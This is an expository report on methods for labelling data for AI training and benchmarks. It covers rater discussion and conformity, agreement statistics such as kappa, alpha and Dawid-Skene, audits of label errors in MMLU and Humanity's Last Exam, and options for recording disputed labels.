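MicroTalk and Cicero used questions with one right answer. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) added a more subjective task, in which workers judged whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic. The researchers put workers in groups of three with one dissenter, although some groups lost a member before the end. After two rounds of written discussion, each worker chose a final label in private and did not have to agree with the others, since "irresolvable" was one of the options.

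Groups were less likely to reach agreement when more of their members blamed their disagreement on a vague definition, contradictory evidence or the subjective nature of the case. But the workers gave these explanations after the discussion, and people who have just failed to agree may be quicker to blame the definition. The type of task made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for these explanations. If the explanations are right, a panel that gets stuck on what a term means should send the item to whoever writes the rubric, because more discussion is unlikely to help.

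On sentences with known answers, workers who discussed them became more accurate. Workers who only reconsidered their answers did not, and neither did those who also saw how others had voted. Each of these two comparison groups had only about 25 workers, so small gains could have gone unnoticed. But Claidière, Trouche and Mercier similarly found, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, that the right answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could argue, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers. Showing raters their colleagues' scores without the reasons therefore exposes them to pressure to agree, with little benefit.

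### Pressure to agree

Schaekermann and colleagues believe their design discouraged conformity. When two workers disagreed with a third, the group settled on the majority's label about half the time. The remaining groups include those that never agreed as well as those the dissenter won over, so although many dissenters held out, they may not have persuaded the others often.

A newer study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), gives more reason to worry. It tested 507 people and several language models as judges. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the judges had to decide which of two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development was true. When panels of similar judges deliberated, minorities that started with the right answer switched more often than minorities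 that started with the wrong one, even when the judges who started out right were more confident. In diverse panels, minorities that started with the wrong answer switched more often. Some of the judges were models, and similar models may conform more readily than people do.

The human panels did best when a weighted vote combined their judgements, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. No method of combining judgements significantly improved the accuracy of language-model panels, even with more judges. A developer therefore can't assume that discussion among a few models can replace a human panel, or that discussion will be more accurate than a well-designed vote.

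Raters revise their judgements privately in step 4, so a dissenter doesn't have to keep disagreeing in front of the others, and the rule about reasons allows them to keep their judgement. Choosing raters with different backgrounds also helps. The LMCA panel could have benefited from this, since most of its members were co-authors.

### Confident and skilful raters

Discussion can still fail to spread a correct answer if the person who has it lacks confidence. Trouche and colleagues describe an experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs adopted the right answer when the more confident partner was right, but seven of 12 adopted the wrong one when the more confident partner was wrong. In a later study by Aramovich and Larson (2013), the only person with the right answer sometimes didn't share it because they weren't confident enough.

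Skill in arguing can also be a problem. In an early version of MicroTalk, almost as many workers gave up a right answer after reading a bad argument as adopted one after reading a good argument. Drapeau and colleagues later wrote some of the counterarguments themselves. Workers changed their answers 46% of the time after reading these and 20% of the time after reading another worker's, but the new answers were no more likely to be right. A panel's best writer may therefore make the labels much more or much less accurate.

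An old remedy is the Delphi method, developed for expert forecasting. The experts stay anonymous and have no direct contact, and a facilitator shares their estimates and reasons over several rounds. Schaekermann and colleagues let workers chat but gave them pseudonyms, such as "Joyful Joliot". People in a small team may recognise one another's style, so the coordinator could also rewrite the reasons in plain wording. The coordinator could also show the minority's reasons first. Collecting written reasons before the discussion ensures that a hesitant rater's point reaches the others.

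Making everyone contribute equally may not help. Schaekermann and colleagues were surprised to find that groups whose members wrote similar amounts were less likely to agree, and less likely to be right when they did agree. Perhaps in the best discussions, one person had spotted something and explained it while the others listened.

### Mistakes that everyone shares

If all the raters make the same mistake, they have no disagreement to discuss. In Trouche and colleagues' experiment, 11 groups began without any member who had the right answer, and only three of them found it. Discussion is evidently better at spreading a correct answer than at discovering one. But those three groups had started out unanimous, so a procedure that has raters discuss only their disagreements would have recorded their original wrong answers as labels.

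A coordinator can reduce this problem by sending the panel a random sample of the items everyone agreed on and asking one rater to make the best case for the opposite label. Including some items with known answers would show how often the panel is unanimous and wrong.

Another option is to use several small panels that don't communicate with each other. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, asked an audience of 5,180 people to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then had one minute to agree on an answer in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 individual first estimates. On questions that the groups didn't discuss, a second attempt reduced the error by less than 3%, so thinking twice doesn't by itself explain the gain.

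Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together but moved the groups' estimates further apart, so the groups' errors were more likely to cancel out when the researchers averaged their answers. A single group's answer was no more accurate than the average of its five members' first estimates. For labels that are scores, these results suggest dividing 12 raters into four panels of three and averaging the panels' scores, instead of having all 12 discuss together.

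The method depends on panels making different mistakes. Some panels will overestimate the height of a tower and others will underestimate it, but four panels of geologists in 1940 would all have rejected continental drift. Philosophers with the same training may have similar blind spots, which dividing them into separate panels won't remove.

### Paying for discussion

A chat in Cicero took a worker 225 seconds on average, while reading one stored counterargument and reconsidering took 14 seconds. Live discussion is also hard to organise. Schaekermann and colleagues had to discard about a quarter of their groups because too many members had dropped out or the remaining members all agreed.

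Discussion among experts takes far more time. If all six LMCA raters attended both meetings in full, they spent a combined 42 to 48 hours, or roughly 50 minutes per critique. At that rate, discussing all 1,461 critiques in the dataset would take about 1,200 rater-hours, more than three times as long as making all its ratings at ten minutes each.

The cheapest approach is to have raters first write down their reasons and review their judgements. If they still disagree widely, they can reply to one another in writing, and meet only about items that remain in dispute. When a discussion is about the instructions, the coordinator should add the answer to the rubric so that later panels don't repeat the argument.

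## Measuring agreement and estimating label error

A developer who has an answer key can count raters' mistakes. Without one, the developer has to infer the error rate from how often raters agree. That inference requires assumptions, most importantly that raters make their mistakes independently.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can look impressive when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 arguments, and each calls 10 of them valid:

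| | Second rater: valid | Second rater: invalid |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: valid | 3 | 7 |
| First rater: invalid | 7 | 83 |

They agree on 86 arguments. But if each had picked 10 arguments at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, because 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

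The raters have covered only 22% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement compares labels of the same item, while expected disagreement compares labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. In this example alpha is 0.23, almost the same as kappa. Alpha has the advantage of working with any number of raters, missing labels and scores. For scores, developers usually square the differences, so scores of 0.3 and 0.4 count as a disagreement of 0.01, and scores of 0.1 and 0.9 as 0.64.

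Neither figure is an error rate. If every argument has one right label, then one rater is wrong each time the two disagree. The 14 disagreements therefore mean that at least 14 of the 200 labels are wrong, so the average error rate is at least 7%. The table sets no useful upper limit, because both raters may be wrong about arguments on which they agree.

A low kappa doesn't prove that raters are careless, either. Suppose each rater gets 7.6% of labels wrong, independently of the other and equally often for valid and invalid arguments. If only about 3% of the arguments are really valid, these raters will produce the table above, with its kappa of 0.22. If half the arguments were valid, the same raters would still agree 86% of the time, but kappa would be 0.72. Developers should therefore be wary of comparing kappas between datasets with different mixes of labels.

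The low kappa is still a useful warning. In the first set, the raters label about 92% of all arguments correctly, but about three-quarters of their "valid" labels are wrong, because valid arguments are rare and the raters mislabel a larger number of invalid ones as valid. If a model were trained on these labels to recognise valid arguments, most of its examples of valid arguments would be invalid.

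### Rater error from double grading

With one more assumption, agreement does give an error rate. In the Open Proof Corpus, pairs of judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs they both graded. Dekoninck and colleagues assume that the judges err independently and all have the same error rate p. Two judges agree when both are right, which has probability (1 − p)², or when both are wrong, which has probability p²:

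0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives p ≈ 5%. The equation also has a solution at p ≈ 95%, because two judges who were nearly always wrong would agree just as often. We can safely rule that out for former olympiad contestants.

It is harder to rule out that judges miss the same flaws. Suppose 10% of the proofs contain a flaw so subtle that every judge passes them. The judges agree on all of these proofs, so the flaws leave no trace in the agreement figure:

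| | No shared mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs with a flaw that every judge misses | 0% | 10% |
| Error rate on the other proofs | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| Agreement between two judges | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Error rate on all proofs | 5.1% | 15.1% |

The 10% is invented, but the judges probably share some mistakes, because the proofs came from models whose output is fluent and rarely shows when they got stuck. The disagreements alone imply an error rate of at least 4.8%, so 5% is close to the minimum. Planting subtle flaws in correct proofs and counting how often two judges miss the same one would help show how much higher the real rate is.

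The mistakes probably aren't spread evenly between the two labels. Most disagreements arose because a judge overlooked an error and so marked a flawed proof as correct. If all mistakes were of this kind, they would fall among the 43% of proofs labelled correct, and about 12% of those labels would be wrong. A developer who trains a model to imitate the proofs labelled correct should therefore plan for an error rate of about 12% rather than the overall rate of 5%.

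### Estimating each rater's reliability

A single agreement figure can't show which of two raters is more careful. Three raters are enough to tell, according to *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), if their labels carry some information about the right answer and their errors are independent. The standard method, the Dawid-Skene model (1979), estimates the right answers and the raters' error rates together, using each to improve the other.

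Suppose Rosa, Sam and Uma label 160 arguments. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that half the arguments are valid and that each rater errs equally often on valid and invalid ones.

1. **Estimate the answers.** The majority vote serves as a first guess. Rosa is outvoted on 14 arguments, Sam on 30 and Uma on 30.
2. **Estimate the error rates.** Judged against the majority, Rosa is wrong 8.75% of the time, and Sam and Uma 18.75% each.
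3. **Estimate the answers again.** Take an argument that only Rosa calls valid. Either she is right and the others are both wrong, which has probability 0.9125 × 0.1875 × 0.1875 ≈ 0.032, or she is wrong and they are both right, which has probability 0.0875 × 0.8125 × 0.8125 ≈ 0.058. The chance that Rosa is right is 0.032 ÷ (0.032 + 0.058), or 36%.
4. **Repeat steps 2 and 3.** Each of these 14 arguments now counts as only 0.64 of a mistake for Rosa, and as 0.36 of a mistake for each of the others. Sam and Uma therefore look less reliable than before, which raises the chance that Rosa is right to 44%, then 48%, then 51%.

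The estimates eventually settle at an error rate of 5% for Rosa and 25% for Sam and Uma:

| Who disagrees with the other two | Arguments | Chance that the majority is right, first estimate | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 86 | 99% | 99% |
| Rosa | 14 | 64% | 32% |
| Sam | 30 | 91% | 95% |
| Uma | 30 | 91% | 95% |

The program now chooses Rosa's label over the other two on all 14 arguments, although nobody specified that she is the better rater. The full model also estimates how common each answer is and gives every rater a separate error rate for each true answer, so it can allow for someone who says "valid" too readily. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide to labelling with language models, recommends the method when several raters label the same items and each may make their own systematic errors.

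Step 3 multiplies Sam's error rate by Uma's. That is correct only if, for a given true answer, a mistake by Sam doesn't make a mistake by Uma more likely. Belief bias violates this assumption, because a believable conclusion inclines both of them to judge an invalid argument valid.

Suppose Sam and Uma always judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, while Rosa judges by logic and never makes a mistake. Belief and logic give different answers for 40 of the 160 arguments, so Rosa is outvoted on only those 40, and Sam and Uma are never outvoted. Starting from the majority vote, the Dawid-Skene method gives Sam and Uma error rates of zero and Rosa an error rate of 25%. Repeating the steps doesn't change these estimates, but their precision makes the result look more trustworthy than a plain vote.

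Items with known answers can supply the starting error rates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined the labels of two language models in this way and took its starting error rates from 400 human labels. For validity labels, the items with known answers should include many on which belief and logic conflict, or the starting error rates will be wrong too.

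An extension called GLAD also estimates how easy each item is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation* gives the chance of a correct label as 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−ability × easiness)), which falls to 50% as easiness approaches zero, so GLAD can detect items on which raters are guessing. It doesn't help with an invalid argument that nearly everyone accepts, because the votes look the same as those for an easy valid argument.

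Dawid-Skene also assumes that each item has one true answer from a fixed list. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that, by design, the method estimates a single answer for contested items, even where raters really differ. *AGORA* (2026), which combines ratings from judge models, shows that Dawid-Skene's fixed categories also don't fit the quality of a philosophical critique, which varies by degrees.

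### Comparing scores in LMCA

People who score arguments rarely give identical numbers, so a measure of agreement has to account for how far apart their scores are. Cooper and colleagues found that a model can improve on the obvious measure, the average squared difference from the human score, without understanding the critiques any better. Suppose every human score is 0 or 1 and a model picks the right one 80% of the time. It does better on this measure by giving scores of 0.17 and 0.83 instead of 0 and 1. In 2025, only a few leading models beat a program that gave every critique the dataset's average score of just over 0.3.

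Their main measure, the weighted pairwise ranking error, uses only the order in which a model puts critiques of the same position. If the model orders two critiques as the human did, the loss is 0. If it reverses them, the loss is the difference between the two human scores, and if it gives them equal scores, the loss is half that difference. For human scores of 0.45 and 0.43, the loss is 0 for the same order, 0.02 for the reverse order and 0.01 for a tie. The measure averages the losses over all pairs for a position, then over all positions.

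Here are two models that rate the same three critiques:

| | Human | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique A | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Critique B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Critique C | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Pairs in the wrong order | – | B and C | A and B |
| Ranking error | – | 0.02 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.007 | 0.50 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.167 |

Both models get one of three comparisons wrong, but Model 2's mistake is rating a mediocre critique above an excellent one. Model 1's mistake hardly matters, and may not be a mistake, since the human ratings differ by only 0.02, which could be noise. Random ratings had an error of 0.173 on the 2025 dataset.

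This measure ignores six of the seven scales and can't use a position with only one critique. A model could also put every critique in the right order while rating all of them far too high. Cooper and colleagues therefore have a second measure, a weighted loss based on the absolute differences between human and model scores. Their example of a model's failure, the critique that finds an "ought" in the premise about Aunt Dahlia's belief, shows how it works:

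| Scale | Weight | Cooper | Claude Opus 4 | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Strength × centrality | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Correctness | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Clarity | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dead weight | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Loss** | | | | **0.73** |

Nguyen's ratings of the same critique differ from Cooper's by only 0.045 on this measure. When the human rates a critique's clarity below 0.5, only the overall and clarity ratings count, at half the weight each, because a rater who can't tell what a critique means can't reliably judge its strength.

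### How well a perfect judge could score

If human ratings are noisy, even a perfect judge will not match them exactly. A second expert gives a first idea of how closely anyone could. Using the weighted loss, Cooper and colleagues compared three colleagues with Cooper's first ratings, and GPT-5, the best model they tested in 2025, with the same ratings:

| Second rater | Critiques | Second rater's loss | GPT-5's loss |
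|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

All three people came closer to Cooper than GPT-5 did, although the margins of error for Kastner and GPT-5 overlap. A perfect judge, with no noise of its own, should get closer than Oesterheld's 0.139, which includes his noise as well as Cooper's.

The 52 critiques that a panel discussed allow a more direct estimate of label error. If we treat the panel's final average as the right answer, a judge that always gave it would have a loss of 0.126 against Cooper's first ratings and 0.079 against the ratings she had rechecked. Rechecking labels therefore helps a test distinguish excellent judges from good ones, because noise in the labels would otherwise hide the difference.

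In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues estimated a ceiling of about 85 out of 100 for LMCA, which is on a different scale from both losses. Epoch AI describes the LMCA score as the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a model that gave every critique half the human score would get 100.

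Noise in the ratings puts a ceiling on how well even a perfect judge can correlate with a rater. If two raters' scores each equal the true quality plus independent noise of the same size, and the scores correlate at r, then a perfect judge correlates with either rater at √r. A ceiling of 0.85 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.72 between the raters.

This calculation again assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If LMCA's raters share a bias, they agree more closely and the estimated ceiling rises, even though their ratings are no more accurate. Developers can use the figure of 85 to judge when small gains on LMCA no longer mean much, but a model that reaches it is not necessarily a perfect judge of arguments.

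### What relabelling finds

The most direct way to look for label errors is to have people relabel existing items. How much this reveals depends on which items they check.

Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, worked with a collection of over 25,000 sentences that crowd workers had labelled as for a thesis, against it or no argument. The workers' kappa was 0.723, above the 0.7 that researchers often accept as reliable. The team took 200 sentences about the minimum wage and rechecked those on which a model had disagreed with the label:

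| Model | Disagreements out of 200 | Only the human label was wrong | Both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31 | 13 | 1 |
| o3-mini | 35 | 10 | 4 |

GPT-4o's disagreements alone show that at least 14 of the 200 labels, or 7%, were wrong. Many of GPT-4o's correct answers were "no argument", for sentences that could support either side outside their original discussion.

GPT-4o's accuracy would rise from 84.5% to 91% if the corrected labels were counted in its favour. Pietroń and colleagues rightly decline to claim the higher figure, since they didn't check the sentences on which the model and the workers agreed. An audit of disagreements alone can only raise the model's score, because it misses cases where both made the same mistake. It is an efficient way to find errors to fix, but a developer needs a random sample to estimate how many labels are wrong.

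*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) used such a sample to check MMLU, a widely used test with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Fourteen experts checked 100 random questions from each subject, looking up the original source where they could. They checked in turn whether the question was clear, whether the options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the answer key had that option. The resulting dataset is called MMLU-Redux.

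They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are flawed, but that only 1.42% have a wrong key in the narrow sense that another option is the right one. Most of the others are unclear or have several right answers, or none. The rates vary greatly by subject:

| Subject | Flawed questions out of 100 | Unclear question or options | No right answer, or several | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57 | 16 | 8 | 33 |
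| Logical fallacies | 26 | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| Formal logic | 13 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Moral disputes | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Philosophy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answer key for one formal logic question has (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as right and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong, though the brackets don't change the meaning. The logic questions have more flaws than the philosophy questions. A question about what a philosopher wrote has an answer that one can look up, so the clean result for philosophy doesn't show that philosophical arguments are easy to label.

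Three of the experts tested their own consistency by relabelling questions from five subjects with many flaws. Kappa for whether a question was flawed at all was 1.0 for formal logic, 0.71 for logical fallacies and 0.64 for human sexuality. The audit is therefore more dependable for formal logic than for the other two.

Removing the flawed virology questions raised Llama 3.1 405B from 16th place to joint first, but only 43 sound questions remained, and a single question separated first place from fifth. In formal logic and professional law, some models scored at least as well on flawed questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues suspect that these models had memorised the answer key, including its errors.

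Wrong answer keys are a bigger problem in deliberately hard tests. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the 2,500-question test *Humanity's Last Exam* by rejecting questions that leading models could answer, then putting the rest through two stages of review and a public review. Suppose 5 of 100 submitted questions have a wrong key, and models give the expected answer to 80% of the sound questions but to none of the faulty ones. Rejecting every question to which models give the expected answer leaves 19 sound questions and 5 faulty ones, so the share with a wrong key rises from 5% to 21%.

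The reviewers responsible for catching errors in Humanity's Last Exam spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for literature research, examined 321 of the exam's chemistry and biology questions with one of its agents and outside experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The exam's makers later did their own check and estimated the error rate at 18%.

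Later audits also found many errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions closely and found that 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or physically impossible. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered the whole exam. Outside experts reviewed each question, and several models attempted it eight times. The team's own experts then passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions only corrected the explanation or the notation, so the 73% of questions that were revised or left uncertain did not all have wrong answers.

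Some corrections are themselves open to dispute. One question was about a method in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. The task was to say how often words would be accepted if the two models were the same. The original answer was "less than always", because computer chips round numbers slightly differently when drafting and when checking. Zhai and colleagues changed it to "always", which is right in theory, but an engineer could defend the original answer.

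On questions whose wording or answer the team changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and other models made similar gains. This suggests that many answers scored as wrong under the old key were right. But the models' attempts had helped the team decide which questions looked suspicious, so part of the gain comes from the method itself. The team was less likely to catch an error in the key when the models gave the same wrong answer.

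The audit was least conclusive where answers are hard to verify. Of the mathematics questions that hadn't passed the first stage, the reviewers found 60% of the answers right and 37% wrong, leaving very few undecided. In the humanities and social sciences, they could confirm fewer than 30% of the answers and marked most of the others uncertain.

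## Deciding what to record when raters disagree

If two raters give an item different labels, the dataset still has to store something, and the best choice depends on why they disagree. Raters who explain their labels usually reveal the cause:

| Cause | Item | One rater | Another rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | Nobody under 18 can vote here, and Mia is 17. So Mia can't vote here. | Valid: she is too young | Invalid: Mia is 19 |
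| An unclear rubric | A woman is wearing headphones. So she is listening to music. | Valid: that's what headphones are for | Invalid: they may be switched off |
| An ambiguous item | All the jurors were not convinced. So no juror was convinced. | Valid: the premise means that none of them were | Invalid: the premise means that not all of them were |
| A real dispute | Nobody acts freely if events before their birth caused the action. | True: they couldn't have done otherwise | False: acting on one's own reasons is enough |

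Every row has one vote each way, so the developer needs the raters' reasons to tell the disagreements apart. With those reasons, the developer can correct the label about Mia, rewrite the rubric to specify whether a conclusion has to be certain or only likely, and label each reading of the argument about the jurors separately. These changes would not resolve the dispute about freedom, because both raters understand the claim and the task.

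### Asking raters for their reasons

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used raters' written reasons to separate errors from legitimate disagreement. Four raters labelled 500 pairs of sentences from MultiNLI as entailment, neutral or contradiction. They could choose more than one label for a pair and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, every rater read all 1,933 reasons, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason for it.

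Some errors were plain slips. One text described Jesuits who made little effort to convert people in Asia, and a rater justified the label "entailment" by writing that the speaker does not understand. All four raters, including the one who wrote this justification, later rejected it.

A pair about newspaper inserts was harder. The text said that their price might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the raters had to judge whether they can cost as much as $5. Two raters chose "neutral" because the text mentions only how low the price may be. A third chose "contradiction" because the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. The third rater later rightly withdrew this label, but two colleagues accepted the reason for it, so relying on colleagues' approval would have kept a wrong label.

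The raters first gave 878 different labels to the 500 pairs, or 1.76 per pair. By the researchers' definition, 129 of these labels (15%) were errors. Removing rejected reasons raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, and keeping only reasons that at least two of the other three raters accepted raised it to 0.69. Some of this rise is automatic, because raters had often disagreed on the labels they rejected. But even after the raters removed their own errors, 1.50 labels per pair remained, so many pairs still had more than one label that a rater would defend.

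Reasons also make errors easier to find. The researchers ranked the 878 labels by how suspicious they looked according to several methods, then counted the errors among the top 100:

| Basis of the ranking | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Chance | About 15 |
| How few of 100 crowd workers chose the label | 35 |
| How few of the four raters chose it | 42 |
| GPT-4's judgement of the reasons | 46 |
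| The other raters' judgement of the reasons | 47 |

Three people who had read the reasons therefore found more errors than 100 people did by voting without reading them. The comparison somewhat favours the three, because they had read the same reasons as the person whose change of mind defined the error. This definition misses any errors by raters who never change their minds, and it counts an error whenever a rater gives up a good but unpopular reading.

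The method is slow: each rater spent about 41 hours on the two rounds, or 20 minutes per pair. But it gives developers data for finer analysis. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) used the two rounds to estimate each item's difficulty separately from lasting differences between the raters.

### Disagreement that more raters don't remove

A cheaper idea is to collect more votes until a clear answer appears. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether one would in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. They had 50 crowd workers judge each of about 500 inferences on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". Carelessness alone would have scattered the ratings around a single value, but for 20% of the inferences the ratings formed a substantial second cluster. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also compared how well models with one cluster and models with several predicted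 ten held-out ratings of each inference. When the two made different predictions, the model with several clusters was nearly always more accurate.

Some of the clusters reflect different views of what a word means. For example, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful and whether someone who "confessed that" something happened must have been telling the truth.

More context didn't help either. In a separate test, workers rated two words, two sentences, or a paragraph followed by a sentence. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Workers mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking, but after reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, they split into two groups. Longer texts are also more tiring, which could explain the higher variance, but tiredness explains separate clusters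 of ratings less well. The clusters were more pronounced for sentences than for words, but no more pronounced for paragraphs than for sentences.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI, choosing pairs on which only three of the original five raters had agreed. The new majority differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. The headphones example comes from this dataset, ChaosNLI. Three of the five original raters had inferred that the woman was listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new raters chose "neutral". On another pair, the new raters split 50 to 50 between "entailment" and "neutral" over whether a person gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety".

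A three-to-two vote can come from a population that nearly agrees or one that is evenly split. Adding raters can show the developer which is the case, but not whether a split is legitimate. A second cluster that reappears in new ratings is not random noise, but it could still reflect a mistake that many people make, such as belief bias.

### Disputed critiques in LMCA

Raters have more to misread in a philosophical argument than in a photo caption. Cooper and colleagues report that differing interpretations were perhaps the largest source of hard-to-resolve disagreements. Raters mostly differed over how to read the critique, and less often over the position or its context. The examples fall into four groups.

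Some positions have no clear main conclusion. For example, a blog post could be defending a single claim or several, and a critique of its opening premise is much more central on some readings than on others.

Other critiques are vague but point towards a good objection. A rater who knows the objection may give the critic credit for it, while another rater judges only what is written. This disagreement was especially common with model-written critiques, some of which made a good point, seemingly by accident, and then continued in a way that showed no grasp of it.

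The raters also disagreed about what someone already concedes by taking a position. One position is that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households and compensating them. A critic replies that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Four raters gave this reply overall scores of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. Anyone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that it restricts choice, so the reply may add little. But the position includes no reason why equality should outweigh choice, so the critic has also found a gap.

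The strength of a critique can depend on how much background knowledge the reader has. One position compares choosing a deaf embryo during fertility treatment with deafening a newborn baby. The critic argues that an act is wrong only if it makes a particular person worse off, and that choosing the embryo makes nobody worse off because the deaf child would otherwise not have existed. Many people find this view of wrongness attractive at first, but philosophers have well-known arguments against it. The raters tried to balance first impressions against the wider debate, but didn't always weigh them the same way. A rubric could avoid this by asking for two scores, one for the critique alone and one that takes the standard replies into account.

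Clearer instructions would do less for the critique that compares a person born without legs with one whose government removed them. All four raters gave it a centrality of 1, so they agreed about its target:

| Rating | Cooper | Kastner | Nguyen | Oesterheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Correctness | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Overall | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

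This critique claims that something is counterintuitive. For such claims, the rubric tells raters to combine their own intuition with a guess at what most people would find intuitive, which leaves plenty of room to differ. A reader can't tell from the average overall score of 0.63 that one rater was unconvinced and three were fairly impressed. If Cooper had been the only rater, the dataset would show a score of 0.35 and no sign of a dispute. Raters could also answer a conditional question, such as how strong the critique is for a reader who shares the intuition. They might agree on that even if they disagree about the intuition itself.

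Experts are divided on the conclusions of philosophical debates. The 2020 PhilPapers survey, by David Bourget and David Chalmers, collected the views of about 1,800 philosophers. Some 59% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism. Another 19% favoured libertarianism, the view that people have free will but could not have it if earlier causes determined their choices, and 11% thought that nobody has free will. In ethics, 37% favoured virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. A majority vote would label compatibilism "true" even though hundreds of specialists disagree, and would give no answer in ethics, where no theory has a majority.

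### What to store

| Option | What the dataset stores | When it is the right choice |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common label | Raters are usually right and make different slips |
| Adjudication | One label, from someone who has read the reasons | Someone can demonstrate the answer, but many raters miss it |
| Soft label | The share of raters who chose each answer | The model has to predict how people will judge an item |
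| Separate labels | One label for each reading | The item is ambiguous |
| Abstention | "Disputed", or nothing | Competent raters understand the item and still disagree |

Majority voting takes little work, but it discards the label of a lone rater who has spotted a real flaw. Discussion or adjudication can save that label, though adjudication puts a lot of trust in one person. An adjudicator should therefore overrule a label only for a reason they can write down. When the dispute is about intuitions, no such reason exists, and the adjudicator would only be adding a vote that counts more than the others.

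Separate labels for each reading work well in the jurors example. The dataset can store "valid if none of the jurors were convinced" and "invalid if only some of them weren't". A model trained on such labels can learn to point out an ambiguity instead of guessing. But labeling more readings quickly adds work, so developers should add a reading only when a rater's reason shows that someone read the item that way.

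Recording no answer when raters disagree keeps contested answers out of the training data. But if developers delete every disputed item, the model never encounters a dispute, and a test built from the remaining items will be too easy. Developers can avoid both problems by labeling these items "disputed" and storing the best reason on each side. The label needs its own standard, or one eccentric rater could get any true statement labeled disputed. One possible standard is that raters on each side agree that the others have understood the item and made no factual or logical mistake.

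Developers who keep each rater's label and reason can later derive a majority, a soft label or a list of readings, but they can't recover individual labels from a stored majority. Even so, Romberg and colleagues found that only 24 of the 103 argument-quality datasets they reviewed provide individual labels.

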